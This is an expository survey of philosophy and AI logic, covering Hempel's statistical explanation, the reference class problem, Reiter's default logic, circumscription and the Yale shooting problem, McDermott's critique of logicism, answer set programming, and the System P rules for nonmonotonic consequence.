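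Hempel held that an argument is a statistical explanation only relative to what we know, and Coffa thought this left him with no statistical explanations at all. We can have good evidence that something is a chair because we know what it is to be a chair. If nothing is a true statistical explanation, then no evidence could give us a reason to believe that an argument is one. Hempel's rule would pick out certain arguments without showing why they explain anything. Coffa also thought the rule worked only because we know so little. Jones may belong to some narrower class, such as people born at the moment when a particular stranger sneezed, in which the frequency of recovery differs. If every class has such a subclass, someone who knew all the facts could not give any statistical explanations.

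This objection has less force against a rule for prediction. A forecast of Jones's recovery ought to depend on what the forecaster knows and change when she learns about the resistant strain. The objection is more serious for explanation because we ordinarily think the cause of Jones's recovery was the same before anyone found out about it.

Coffa proposed counting only those differences that a law of nature connects with the outcome, which would exclude the sneeze. He admitted that he had not yet made this connection precise. Railton (1978) gave up trying to show that the event was to be expected. He explains a chance event by describing the mechanism that produced it, which requires neither maximal specificity nor a reference to anyone's knowledge. His account applies only where probabilities measure objective physical chances, so it suits radon better than Jones, whose probability of 0.90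 may just reflect our ignorance about his strain.

### Improbable events and statistical relevance

Hempel also used the example of an urn with 999 white balls and one black one. His account could explain the drawing of a white ball, since it had probability 0.999, but not the drawing of the black one. Richard Jeffrey objected, in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference* (1969), that we understand the improbable results of a chance process as well as the probable ones. The same urn and drawing procedure produce both colors, so whoever understands how a white ball came up also understands how the black one could.

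Hempel's requirement of high probability may not fit his own model. Salmon (1977) pointed out that Hempel's writings leave it unclear whether a statistical explanation is an argument whose conclusion we accept, or a statement of how strongly the premises support the conclusion, as in Carnap. On the second reading, the support can be weak or strong, so the requirement has no purpose.

High probability isn't sufficient for explanation either. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within about a week, but so does almost everyone who doesn't. The vitamin therefore doesn't explain the recovery, even though Hempel's model would accept it as an explanation if no one had compared the two groups.

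In Wesley Salmon's 1971 statistical relevance model, an explanation must cite factors that change the probability of the outcome, but that probability need not be high. We start with a broad reference class, here the 2,000 patients. Since 1,000 of them recovered quickly, the initial probability is 0.50. We then divide the class by every factor that changes the probability, until each part is homogeneous, meaning that no further factor would change the probability within it. The table yields two parts. Patients with the ordinary strain who took penicillin have a 0.99 probability of quick recovery, and the other 1,100 have a probability of 0.10. To explain what happened to Jones, we give these probabilities and say which part he belongs to. If he had the resistant strain and recovered anyway, the same probabilities explain his recovery, which some find odd because his strain made recovery less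 likely.

We don't need to divide the 1,100 patients any further, because penicillin makes no difference to those with the resistant strain. Salmon's term for this is screening off. C screens off B from A if

P(A | B and C) = P(A | C), but P(A | B) differs from P(A | C).

The equation states that A and B are conditionally independent given C. Resistance screens off penicillin from recovery because resistant patients recover with probability 0.10 whether or not they take penicillin. Among penicillin patients as a whole, the probability of recovery is 0.90. In the earlier example of the two streets, dry weather screens off the wetness of one street from the wetness of the other.

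Homogeneity requires a restriction much like Hempel's exceptions. We can always divide patients into those who recovered and those who did not, so unless we limit the factors we may divide by, only classes in which everyone or no one recovers will be homogeneous. Frequencies can also fail to identify the cause. Coffa borrowed a case from Michael Scriven in which an atom bomb falls on a bridge, but dynamite destroys the bridge a fraction of a second before the bomb explodes. Dynamite makes no difference to the probability that a bridge under an exploding atom bomb is destroyed, even though it caused the destruction in this case.

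### The reference class problem

Coffa regarded Hempel's ambiguity as a new form of the older reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome may differ between them. To get a probability for the case, we need to choose a class, which requires a rule for deciding which of the known differences between cases matter. Philosophers call the step from the frequency in a class to a probability for one of its members direct inference. Logicians who replaced frequencies with default rules such as "birds fly" later met a similar problem when two of these rules conflicted.

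Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, recommended the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. In practice this is a compromise, because narrower classes usually contain fewer cases and their frequencies are less reliable. Reichenbach admitted that his rule doesn't always yield a single answer. Hempel added that its answers may not be probabilities. If two outcomes exclude each other, the probability that one or the other occurs should be the sum of their separate probabilities. But our reliable statistics on each outcome, and on whether either occurs, may come from different classes, and then the numbers need not sum this way.

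Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that treating probabilities as something other than frequencies does not avoid the problem, because the other main interpretations of probability face versions of it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies his argument to medicine. A doctor who regards a patient's probability of recovery as her own degree of belief still has to decide which facts about other patients should determine it.

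*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statisticians who make many predictions at once can use purely statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem efficiently across the whole set, but that these tools can't solve it for one individual.

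## Default logic and the Yale shooting problem

Hempel's statistical laws came with probabilities, but most everyday knowledge doesn't. People know that birds fly and that a parked car stays where its driver left it. They also know that these rules have exceptions, but they haven't counted them. From the late 1950s, the computer scientist John McCarthy wanted to express such knowledge in mathematical logic. His *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) describes programs that store facts about a problem as logical sentences and use logical inference to decide which actions will achieve their goals.

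In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove from axioms that a man who looks up a friend's number and dials it will end up talking to him. The proof failed because their axioms did not imply that the man still had his telephone after looking up the number, or that the friend was still at home. They could add an axiom for each of these facts, but a general program would need one for almost every pairing of an action with a fact it leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 500 facts, it could need 50,000 axioms. They called this the frame problem.

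A person making a plan assumes that things stay as they are unless something changes them, and drops that assumption on learning of a change. Classical logic cannot capture this default because it is monotonic, meaning that new premises never invalidate a conclusion. Around 1980 McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, and Drew McDermott with Jon Doyle each published a nonmonotonic logic. Many researchers assumed that these logics would solve the frame problem.

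### Default rules and extensions

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may overturn. The journal version appeared in 1980. A default rule has three parts, which the summary *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* calls the prerequisite, the justifications and the consequent. With a single justification we can write it as

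prerequisite : justification / consequent.

Someone who believes the prerequisite, and whose other beliefs are consistent with the justification, may adopt the consequent. "Birds fly" becomes

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x).

A default theory consists of a set of facts, W, and a set of default rules, D. For example, D might contain the rule that a bird flies if it is consistent to assume that it does. If W contains only the fact that Tweety is a bird, we can conclude that Tweety flies. If we add that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, the rule's justification, that Tweety flies, contradicts W. The rule no longer applies, so we can't draw the conclusion, even though W still contains the original fact.

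The justification may also mention something other than the consequent. For the wet streets we could write

Wet : Rain and not Cleaned / Rain.

Someone who learns that the city cleaned the street can no longer apply this rule and so has no opinion about rain. Default logic can therefore express undercutting defeaters, which semantic inheritance networks can't.

The definition contains a circle. To apply a rule we must know that its justification is consistent with everything we will end up believing, and that depends on which rules we apply. Reiter dealt with this by a guess and a check:

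1. Guess a set of beliefs E.
2. Starting from W, keep adding whatever follows by deduction, together with the consequent of any rule whose prerequisite we have already derived and whose justification is consistent with E.
3. If this produces exactly E, then E is an extension.

The check excludes ungrounded beliefs. Suppose W is empty and the only rule permits us to assume *p* if *p* is consistent. The guess "not *p*" blocks the rule, but step 2 does not produce "not *p*", so the guess fails. The guess "*p*" passes because the rule applies and produces *p*.

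Some theories have no extension. One example is a theory whose only rule lets us conclude "not *p*" if *p* is consistent with E. If E lacks "not *p*", the rule adds it, and if E contains "not *p*", the rule doesn't apply and nothing else supplies it. Reiter showed that this can't happen when every rule is normal, meaning that its justification and consequent are the same. He also worked out a complete proof theory for normal rules.

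Other theories have several extensions. In the standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Applying either rule blocks the other, so one extension contains "Nixon is a pacifist" and another contains its negation. A brave reasoner accepts whatever is in at least one extension, while a cautious reasoner accepts only what is in all of them, which here is only the given facts and their logical consequences.

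Withholding judgment is reasonable for Nixon, but we want to conclude that a penguin doesn't fly. If "penguins don't fly" is also only a default, since someone may one day breed a penguin that does, then Tweety the penguin has one extension in which he flies and one in which he doesn't. People prefer the rule about the narrower class, as Reichenbach preferred the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics. Reiter's logic doesn't favor either extension, so someone has to write the exception into the bird rule by changing its justification to "Flies(x) and not Penguin(x)", and then do the same for ostriches. Poole (1985) defined when one default theory is more specific than another, so that a program could choose between conflicting answers without these handwritten exceptions. Specificity doesn't help with Nixon, because neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subclass of the other.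 Hempel's 1968 rule has the same limit for classes that only partly overlap.

### Circumscription

McCarthy's own logic, circumscription, uses axioms instead of special rules. We write axioms with an abnormality predicate, for example "every bird that is not abnormal flies", and add an axiom that nothing is abnormal unless it has to be. A model of the axioms is a possible state of affairs in which they are all true. A model is minimal if no other model that agrees with it on everything else has a smaller set of abnormal things, where "smaller" means a proper subset. Whatever follows from the circumscribed axioms is true in every minimal model, so circumscription corresponds to the cautious reading of default logic. The converse holds only in some cases. What McCarthy called a simple abnormality theory minimizes a single abnormality predicate and lets everything else vary. He wanted the conclusions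 to depend only on the facts that a program takes into account, without anyone choosing what to minimize for each problem.

### Load, wait, shoot

Hardly anyone had checked whether these logics gave the right answers on practical problems. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried a problem that seemed easy, which was to predict whether a living person dies after someone else loads a gun, waits for a while and shoots them.

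They stated the problem in McCarthy and Hayes's situation calculus. A situation is an interval during which no fact changes, and do(e, s) is the situation that results when event e happens in situation s. AB(f, e, s) means that fact f is abnormal with respect to event e in s, so that f may stop being true. They used four axioms:

1. The victim is alive in S₀.
2. The gun is loaded in do(load, s), for every s.
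3. If the gun is loaded in s, then the victim is dead in do(shoot, s), and AB(Alive, shoot, s) holds.
4. If f is true in s and AB(f, e, s) is false, then f is true in do(e, s).

Axiom 4 is the default that facts persist, and it replaces the thousands of frame axioms. Loading the gun leads to situation S₁, waiting leads to S₂, and shooting leads to S₃. Without minimization, the axioms imply only that the victim is alive in S₀ and the gun is loaded in S₁. Circumscribing AB should determine the remaining facts.

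Some abnormality has to occur. The gun is loaded in S₁. If it is still loaded in S₂, axiom 3 implies that being alive is abnormal with respect to the shot. If it isn't, axiom 4 implies that being loaded was abnormal with respect to the waiting. Both possibilities describe a complete history:

| | The victim dies | The gun becomes unloaded |
|---|---|---|
| S₁, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
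| S₂, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | dead | alive |
| Abnormality | AB(Alive, shoot, S₂) | AB(Loaded, wait, S₁) |

Each history contains one abnormality, and neither history's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both are minimal. A cautious reasoner can conclude that the victim is alive in S₂, but not whether he is alive in S₃. We know that waiting doesn't unload guns. The axioms include no way for it to do so, but they don't rule it out either, and circumscription treats an unexplained unloading as no worse than a death that axiom 3 explains.

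The same thing happens in default logic, with a normal default that assumes "not AB(f, e, s)" for each fact, event and situation. It also happens in McDermott and Doyle's logic, and when the situation calculus is replaced with a different way of representing time. The result surprised people partly because the Nixon example has two rules that plainly conflict, whereas here the conflict is between instances of a single rule. If we assume normality from the earliest event forward, the gun stays loaded, and we can deduce that the shot is abnormal for the victim. If we begin with the last event and assume that the victim survives it normally, we can deduce that the gun was not loaded, so something abnormal happened during the waiting.

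One possible response is to choose the extension we want. Reiter had described default reasoning as selecting an extension and reasoning within it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott objected that there is no general procedure for isolating one extension, and that a logic that gives one sensible and one silly account of events hasn't represented the problem. Their paper won a prize at the 1986 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and a revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

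### The repairs

We get the right answer if we assume normality in order of time, earliest first. Yoav Shoham called the resulting models chronologically minimal. Of two histories, we prefer the one that is normal at the earliest point where their abnormalities differ. The two shooting histories first differ during the waiting, when only the history in which the gun becomes unloaded has an abnormality, so we prefer the other and conclude that the victim dies. Vladimir Lifschitz's pointwise circumscription gave the same result by minimizing abnormality at one combination of fact, event and situation at a time, in an order that the axioms specify.

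Henry Kautz pointed out in 1986 that assuming changes happen as late as possible can lead to unwarranted conclusions about the past. Suppose a man parks his car at nine in the morning, returns at five and finds it gone. The assumption implies that the thief took the car just before five, but we can conclude only that someone took it between nine and five. McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, had the same worry about giving earlier events priority, since we sometimes reason about the past from the present, and he was willing to use such priorities only as a temporary expedient. Hanks and McDermott had also noticed that preferring late changes could give the wrong answer, because if years pass between the loading and the shot, it may be reasonable to expect an empty gun.

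McCarthy found the reason for the trouble in a simpler example of Lifschitz's. Someone plans to put block A on block B (call this *a*₁) and then put B on block C (*a*₂). A block with something on top of it can't be moved, so there are three axioms:

1. If nothing is abnormal about *a*₁, it succeeds.
2. If *a*₁ succeeds, *a*₂ fails.
3. If nothing is abnormal about *a*₂, it succeeds.

We expect *a*₁ to succeed and prevent *a*₂, but there is a second minimal model in which *a*₁ fails for no reason and *a*₂ succeeds. "If *a*₁ succeeds, *a*₂ fails" is logically equivalent to "*a*₁ and *a*₂ don't both succeed", which treats the two actions alike, and exchanging *a*₁ and *a*₂ only swaps the other two axioms. So every model has a mirror image, and a method that depends only on which models make the axioms true can't choose between them. McCarthy concluded that a solution must take into account which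 side of "if… then" a sentence is on, or use a notation that makes causes explicit.

Lifschitz adopted the second option in 1987. His axioms list what each action causes: loading causes the gun to be loaded, and firing a loaded gun causes the victim to stop being alive. Circumscription then minimizes the list of causes, and a fact changes only if an action causes it to. This rules out the history in which the gun becomes unloaded, because waiting would have to be added as a cause of unloading. The expected history needs no addition, since the axioms already list the deadly effect of shooting. The drawback is that the axioms must list indirect effects too. Shooting a walking turkey also stops it walking, and if the axioms omit this, the default that facts persist implies that the dead turkey is still walking.

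Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, noted the "flurry of responses" to the shooting problem and added one that keeps the abnormality predicate. They proposed that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. The axioms also cover shots that nobody fires. In both histories the gun is loaded and the victim alive in S₁, so a shot then would have killed him, and by axiom 3 this counts as an abnormality of shooting in such a state. In the history where he dies, S₂ is a state of the same kind, so his death adds no new abnormality. The history where the gun becomes unloaded during the wait has the same abnormality plus one for waiting, so it is no longer minimal.

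Reiter returned to classical logic. Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, proposed a single successor state axiom for each fact that can change, which gives every condition under which that fact is true after an action. If firing empties the gun, the axioms for the shooting example are

Loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot)

Alive(do(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

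The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading, or the gun was loaded before and the action was not shooting. The victim is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before and the action was not firing a loaded gun. We also need axioms stating that load, wait and shoot are different actions. In S₁ the gun is loaded because the action was loading. Waiting is not shooting, so in S₂ the gun is still loaded and the victim is still alive. The next action is firing the loaded gun, so he is not alive in S₃. These conclusions all follow by deduction. The 500 facts of the earlier example now need about 500 axioms instead of up to 50,000.

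The default is still there, but the person who writes the axioms now applies it in advance. By writing ↔ instead of a one-way arrow from causes to effects, she asserts that she has listed every cause. If she later learns that the safety officer can unload the gun, she cannot just add this fact as a premise. She has to rewrite the axiom for Loaded, and the logic has no rules for how to do so.

Reiter calls this "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his subtitle. The version that Brachman and Levesque (2005) teach cannot represent hidden events, simultaneous actions or how long an action takes. For example, if a parked car is stolen unseen and the recorded actions are parking and waiting, the axioms imply that the car is still there, and the discovery that it isn't contradicts them. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem,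 which successor state axioms solve, from the inferential one, which they don't. After a hundred actions, a program must still work out fact by fact that almost nothing has changed.

Hanks and McDermott made an objection that applies to all the more elaborate versions of circumscription. McCarthy's idea was that one simple, general addition to logic would minimize abnormality in the right way for any subject. But if each subject needs its own ordering, the ordering is the real theory of how to reason about that subject. Circumscription only restates it, and people must justify the ordering on other grounds. Hanks and McDermott would have thought better of the new axioms if these had yielded further, unforeseen conclusions. In practice it was hard to work out what the axioms implied for a sizable theory, and the implications were often unwelcome. The objection has force, but it applies less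 to the causal accounts, since an author would want to write down "shooting a loaded gun kills" anyway.

### McDermott's critique and the replies

McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, criticized a research program that Hayes had launched in 1978 with his *Naive Physics Manifesto*, which called for an all-out effort to state common-sense knowledge of the physical world in first-order logic. Hayes hoped that researchers could study this knowledge without also writing the computer programs that would use it. Reichgelt (1987) counted McCarthy, Hayes, Robert Moore, James Allen, Jerry Hobbs and McDermott himself among the "logicists" under attack.

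McDermott's argument starts from the view, shared by nearly everyone in the field, that intelligent programs need a great deal of knowledge. Logicists added that people should write this knowledge down before they write the programs. Without a program to run, though, they could check the sentences only by asking what follows from them, and deduction was the only sufficiently exact account of what follows. The plan therefore makes sense only if deduction covers a large part of reasoning, and McDermott thought that very few interesting inferences are deductions. For example, someone who sees an empty soda cup and infers how it came to be empty has not deduced it, and people do not prove that their plans will work.

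McDermott considered six defenses of logicism and rejected them all. One was to add a metatheory, a second set of axioms about how to use the first. He replied that nothing general could be said about such theories, and that anyone who made one powerful enough would in effect be programming. Another defense was nonmonotonic logic. He rejected it because of the shooting problem and because his own nonmonotonic logic was uncomputable.

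The journal *Computational Intelligence* printed McDermott's paper with a set of replies. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared him with a disillusioned Communist, but one too reasonable to become a fanatical opponent. Others accepted much of his diagnosis. Doyle, who had designed the uncomputable logic with him, argued in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987) that logicists mistake reasoning, which is an activity, for a structure. Almost everything that follows from a person's beliefs is useless to her, so which inference she should make next depends on what she wants as well as on what she believes. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore differ in how well they reason. Doyle proposed treating a default as a preference for making a certain assumption, which a program can compute with easily. He kept the logicists' aim of writing things down first,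 but extended it to preferences and plans.

Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, also thought that McDermott had not gone far enough. In their view, logic can check whether a line of reasoning is sound but doesn't help anyone find one. They used his example of deciding whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain, which draws on geometry, topology and the properties of wire. Logicists hoped that if experts stated all of this in one language, the pieces would work together without further effort. Bobrow and Stefik, who built knowledge-based systems at Xerox, had found that someone must put each piece where a program can use it. They also objected to writing knowledge down without testing it in use, because much of what an expert knows emerges only when she watches a program go wrong.

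McCarthy was less worried. His draft *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) conceded that the inference from the soda cup involves more than deduction, but held that deduction is an essential part of it, and that someone planning within a model of a situation does something very like proving that the plan will work. He thought Hayes's formalism was on the wrong track, and he agreed with McDermott that adding a metatheory is no defense, because the original theory has to be adequate too. He was confident about nonmonotonic reasoning, since the subject was under ten years old and his group had already produced two formalisms that solved the shooting problem. McCarthy wrote that McDermott could no doubt find new difficulties, but that logicists would keep working until someone found a much better method that wasn't "just logic in disguise".

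Another set of notes in McCarthy's files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), challenges the claim that few inferences are deductions. It argues that the relevant question is which inferences people can usefully carry out as deductions, and that the answer changes over time. Someone who sees that two sides of a triangle are equal and concludes that two of its angles are equal may be relying on a picture, but deductive geometry lets us prove the conclusion. Recognizing that a program tests for prime numbers was not a deduction until logicians gave the programming language a formal semantics. Each of these extensions took years of work on foundations, and common-sense physics can be expected to take as long, according to the notes.

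This is a fair answer to the charge that logicism can't succeed, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know if it had. A formalization of geometry can be checked against known theorems, and a semantics for a programming language can be checked against its compiler. A theory of persistence was tested by whether it gave the expected answers about guns, blocks and cars. Each repair handled the examples its inventor had in mind, but often failed on the next one. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, thought the difficulty was even greater, because large bodies of knowledge contain contradictions, and classical logic allows us to derive anything from a contradiction.

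### The cost of computing with defaults

Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that defaults make the general problem harder in default logic, although they are meant to save effort, as when a person assumes that the gun stays loaded instead of checking. He considered three questions about propositional theories, in which sentences have no variables: whether a theory has any extension, whether a brave reasoner accepts a given sentence, and whether a cautious one does.

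Ordinary propositional deduction is already hard. No one knows an algorithm that always decides quickly whether a sentence follows from its premises, although a counterexample is easy to check once found. Problems whose positive answers are easy to check form the class NP. Gottlob's first two questions are complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, the next level up, which means that they are as hard as any problem in that class. The cautious question is complete for Π₂ᵖ, which contains the same problems as Σ₂ᵖ with the yes and no answers swapped. The difficulty has two sources in Reiter's definition. We must find a suitable set of defaults among all their combinations, and even to check one set, we must test whether each justification is consistent, which is itself an NP-complete problem.

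The number of extensions can also grow exponentially. If 20 people are each both a Quaker and a Republican, each can be judged a pacifist or not, and the theory has 2²⁰, or about a million, extensions. When sentences may contain variables, as "birds fly" does, all three questions become undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. Researchers found restricted kinds of default theory with fast algorithms, but the restrictions were often too severe for practical use.

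Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 and led until his death in 2023, has been the largest attempt to write down common sense by hand. Its staff entered millions of assertions in a logical language, most of them as defaults that other assertions can override. They divided the assertions into contexts that need be consistent only internally, which limits the damage from contradictions. For speed, they came to rely on more than a thousand specialized reasoning modules, with general logical deduction as a last resort. McCarthy judged Cyc useful but thought it would need further advances in logic to reach its potential. Cyc's history fits Bobrow and Stefik's view better than Hayes's, since the knowledge became usable only after people had built specialized modules to reason with it.

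### What survived

The logics did better as tools for exact problems than as theories of common sense. Their most widely used descendant is answer set programming, which grew out of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. In Prolog, "not *p*" means that the program has failed to prove *p*. Mott's *Default non-monotonic logic* grouped this idea with default logic and circumscription among four logics that exploit failure to prove. McCarthy had noticed that Prolog handles the blocks correctly. The rule "*a*₂ succeeds if not *a*₁" lets the program conclude that *a*₂ succeeds when it fails to prove *a*₁, but doesn't let it conclude *a*₁ when it fails to prove that *a*₂ succeeds.

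In 1988 Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz gave such rules an exact meaning that resembles Reiter's guess and check. We guess a set of conclusions, delete every rule containing a "not" that the guess contradicts, drop the remaining "not" conditions, and see whether the rules that are left derive exactly the guess. If they do, the guess is an answer set. Four rules are enough for the shooting example:

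- The gun is loaded at time t + 1 if someone loads it at t.
- The gun is loaded at t + 1 if it is loaded at t and not unloaded at t + 1.
- The victim is dead at t + 1 if someone shoots at t and the gun is loaded at t.
- The victim is alive at t + 1 if he is alive at t and not dead at t + 1.

The program has one answer set, in which the victim dies. No rule has the conclusion that the gun is unloaded, so no answer set contains that claim. We also can't infer from the victim's survival that the gun was empty, because the rules run only from conditions to conclusions. Kautz's stolen car problem needs an additional rule that allows a theft in any hour but doesn't require one, so the programmer still has to think of theft in advance. If the car must be gone by five, there are eight answer sets, one for each hour from nine to five. The cautious conclusion, which holds in all of them, is that someone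 took the car during the day.

Finding an answer set for an ordinary program without variables is NP-complete, one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy than the corresponding question for default logic. Modern solvers are fast enough for industrial problems. Gelfond and colleagues used the method to help flight controllers plan around failures in the space shuttle's thruster system. Torsten Schaub's group at Potsdam, which develops the solver clingo, has computed train timetables on data from Swiss Federal Railways. In these uses the defaults serve mainly as a compact notation and don't have to capture what a sensible person would assume. People can check a timetable against the tracks and the trains.

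Action languages apply the same ideas to planning. A user writes "shoot causes not alive if loaded" and declares which facts persist, and a program translates this into rules with a precise meaning. Most automatic planners use the more restricted Planning Domain Definition Language, in which an action changes only the facts listed as its effects. McDermott chaired the committee that published it in 1998, and so helped make the persistence default part of the standard planning language, where its meaning is fixed by convention.

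Argumentation frameworks keep the idea that one argument can defeat another but ignore the arguments' internal logic. In 1995, Phan Minh Dung proposed representing a dispute as a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. For example, we might argue that it rained because the street is wet. The argument that the city cleaned the street attacks this one, and the argument that the cleaners are on strike attacks the one about cleaning. Nothing attacks the strike argument, so we accept it and reject the cleaning argument. The rain argument then has no accepted attacker, so we accept it again. In the Nixon example, the arguments from his religion and from his party attack each other. A skeptic accepts neither, while each of Dung's stable extensions, like each of Reiter's extensions, includes one or the other.

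Dung showed that default logic and a version of Pollock's system are special cases of his framework. Researchers have applied it to legal reasoning and conflicting medical evidence, and have held regular competitions between solvers since 2015. But the framework takes the arguments and attacks as given, so somebody still has to decide what counts as an argument and when one attacks another.

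## Rationality postulates for nonmonotonic consequence

Researchers mostly judged the nonmonotonic logics of the 1980s by trying them on examples such as the shooting problem. In 1985 the logician Dov Gabbay instead asked what conditions the consequence relation of any such logic must meet, and proposed three. A logic's consequence relation specifies which conclusions follow from which premises. ARC later took the same approach when it listed coherence properties for heuristic estimators.

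Gabbay had no theory of meaning to check his conditions against. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), added conditions and supplied such a theory. They treat "birds normally fly" as a pair of sentences, which we can write bird ⇝ flies. The notation a ⇝ b means that someone who learns a is willing to conclude b but may have to withdraw it later.

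### The rules of System P

Their main system, System P, has six rules.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | a ⇝ a | Every premise is one of its own conclusions. |
| Left Logical Equivalence | If a and b are logically equivalent and a ⇝ c, then b ⇝ c | The wording of a premise makes no difference. |
| Right Weakening | If a ⇝ b and b logically implies c, then a ⇝ c | Whatever a conclusion logically implies is also a conclusion. |
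| And | If a ⇝ b and a ⇝ c, then a ⇝ (b and c) | We may combine two conclusions from the same premise. |
| Or | If a ⇝ c and b ⇝ c, then (a or b) ⇝ c | If either premise would support a conclusion, knowing that one of them holds is enough. |
| Cautious Monotonicity | If a ⇝ b and a ⇝ c, then (a and b) ⇝ c | Learning something we expected doesn't remove a conclusion. |

Another of Gabbay's conditions, Cut, follows from these six: if a ⇝ b and (a and b) ⇝ c, then a ⇝ c. Suppose we expect rain tonight, and expect the horse Fireball to win tomorrow if it rains. By Cut, we should expect Fireball to win. Now suppose we expect both rain and a win for Fireball. By Cautious Monotonicity, we should still expect the win once it starts raining. Together, the two rules imply that our conclusions stay the same when we learn something we already expected.

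Default logic violates Cautious Monotonicity, as David Makinson showed, even when every default is normal. Take two defaults about a colleague:

1. Assume that Ann is in her office.
2. If Ann is in her office or in the library, assume that she is not in her office.

Without any facts, only default 1 can apply, since nothing yet implies the condition of default 2. We conclude that Ann is in her office, and so that she is in her office or in the library. Default 2 still can't apply, because its conclusion would contradict that of default 1. If we are then told that Ann is in her office or in the library, which we already believed, default 2 can apply before default 1. This produces a second extension in which she is in the library, so a cautious reasoner no longer concludes that Ann is in her office.

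Default logic also violates Or. Suppose one default lets us assume that a party will be great if we know John is coming, and another lets us assume the same if we know Cathy is coming. If we know only that at least one of them is coming, we can't apply either default, because we can't derive either condition. Circumscription obeys Cut and Cautious Monotonicity, at least when all the relevant models are finite. But it translates "penguins normally fly" and "normally, a thing is not a penguin or it flies" the same way, although the first is false and the second is reasonable among birds.

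From the rules penguin ⇝ bird, penguin ⇝ not flies, and bird ⇝ flies, System P derives penguin ∧ bird ⇝ not flies, without the handwritten exceptions that Reiter's logic needs.

- By Cautious Monotonicity, (penguin and bird) ⇝ not flies, so the rule about the narrower class prevails.
- By Right Weakening and Or, it follows that bird ⇝ (not a penguin, or doesn't fly).
- By And, we can combine this with bird ⇝ flies. A bird that flies, and that either isn't a penguin or doesn't fly, is not a penguin. So bird ⇝ not penguin.

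System P has no transitivity rule, so we can't chain penguin ⇝ bird and bird ⇝ flies to infer that penguins fly. It also has no contraposition rule, which would turn a ⇝ b into not b ⇝ not a. Kraus and colleagues left out these rules because adding either one to the others would make the logic monotonic.

### Preferential models

An idea of Shoham's led to the theory of meaning that Gabbay lacked. A preferential model is a set of states, each of which makes every sentence true or false, and an ordering of the states by how normal they are, which may leave some pairs unranked. In such a model, a ⇝ b holds if, among the states where a is true, b is true in all the most normal ones. McCarthy's minimal models work in the same way.

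Cautious Monotonicity holds under this definition. Suppose that b and c are both true in all the most normal a-states, and let s be one of the most normal states in which a and b are true. If s were not also one of the most normal a-states, then one of the most normal a-states would be more normal than s. But b would be true in that state too, which contradicts our choice of s. So s is one of the most normal a-states, and c is true in it.

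Kraus and colleagues proved that a consequence relation obeys the rules of System P if and only if some preferential model generates it. This partly answers Spohn's complaint that theories of defeasible reasoning had no counterpart to the semantics of modal logic. But Kraus and colleagues regarded the rules as the main object and the models as a technical tool for studying them, and their case for the rules still rests on the reader's judgment about the Fireball example.

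### Probabilities arbitrarily close to 1

The philosopher Ernest Adams had already found the same rules while studying conditional statements, which he interpreted probabilistically. On his reading, a list of rules entails a ⇝ b if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that P(b | a) is at least 1 − ε whenever each listed rule has a conditional probability of at least 1 − δ. *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (Lehmann and Magidor, 1992) gives a new proof that, for any finite and consistent list, this definition yields exactly the conclusions of System P.

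The And rule holds on this reading because the uncertainty of a conjunction (1 minus its probability) is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its conjuncts. If b and c each have uncertainty at most δ given a, then the chance that at least one of them is false is at most 2δ. Choosing δ = ε/2 keeps this at or below ε.

Small uncertainties in the premises can add up. Twenty premises with probability 0.95 each have an uncertainty of 0.05, and these add up to 1, so their conjunction can have probability 0. This happens in a lottery with 20 tickets and one winner, where each ticket loses with probability 0.95 but they cannot all lose. If the premises were independent, their conjunction would have probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

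Henry Kyburg introduced the lottery paradox in 1961. Suppose a person accepts every statement with a probability of at least 0.95 and also accepts the conjunction of any statements she accepts. In a fair lottery with 20 tickets and one winner, she accepts that each ticket will lose, and therefore that all of them will, although she knows that one will win. A higher threshold below 1 doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a larger lottery. Kyburg responded by giving up the conjunction rule.

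System P includes the conjunction rule, And, so "normally" can't mean "with at least some fixed probability below 1". Suppose that it rained the night before 90 of 100 races, and that Fireball won 90 of the races, 80 of them after rain. With a threshold of 0.9, we expect rain and we expect a win. The probability of both is only 0.8, so And fails. The probability of a win given rain is 80/90, or about 0.89, so Cautious Monotonicity fails too. James Hawthorne and Makinson later studied the weaker rules that hold for every threshold, and found that adding And to them gives back System P.

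Adams's reading avoids the paradox, but it prevents someone using System P from stating of every ticket that it will normally lose, which most people would regard as obvious. The probabilities of "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on can't all approach 1 while one of the 20 tickets is sure to win, so a list that contains all these rules is inconsistent.
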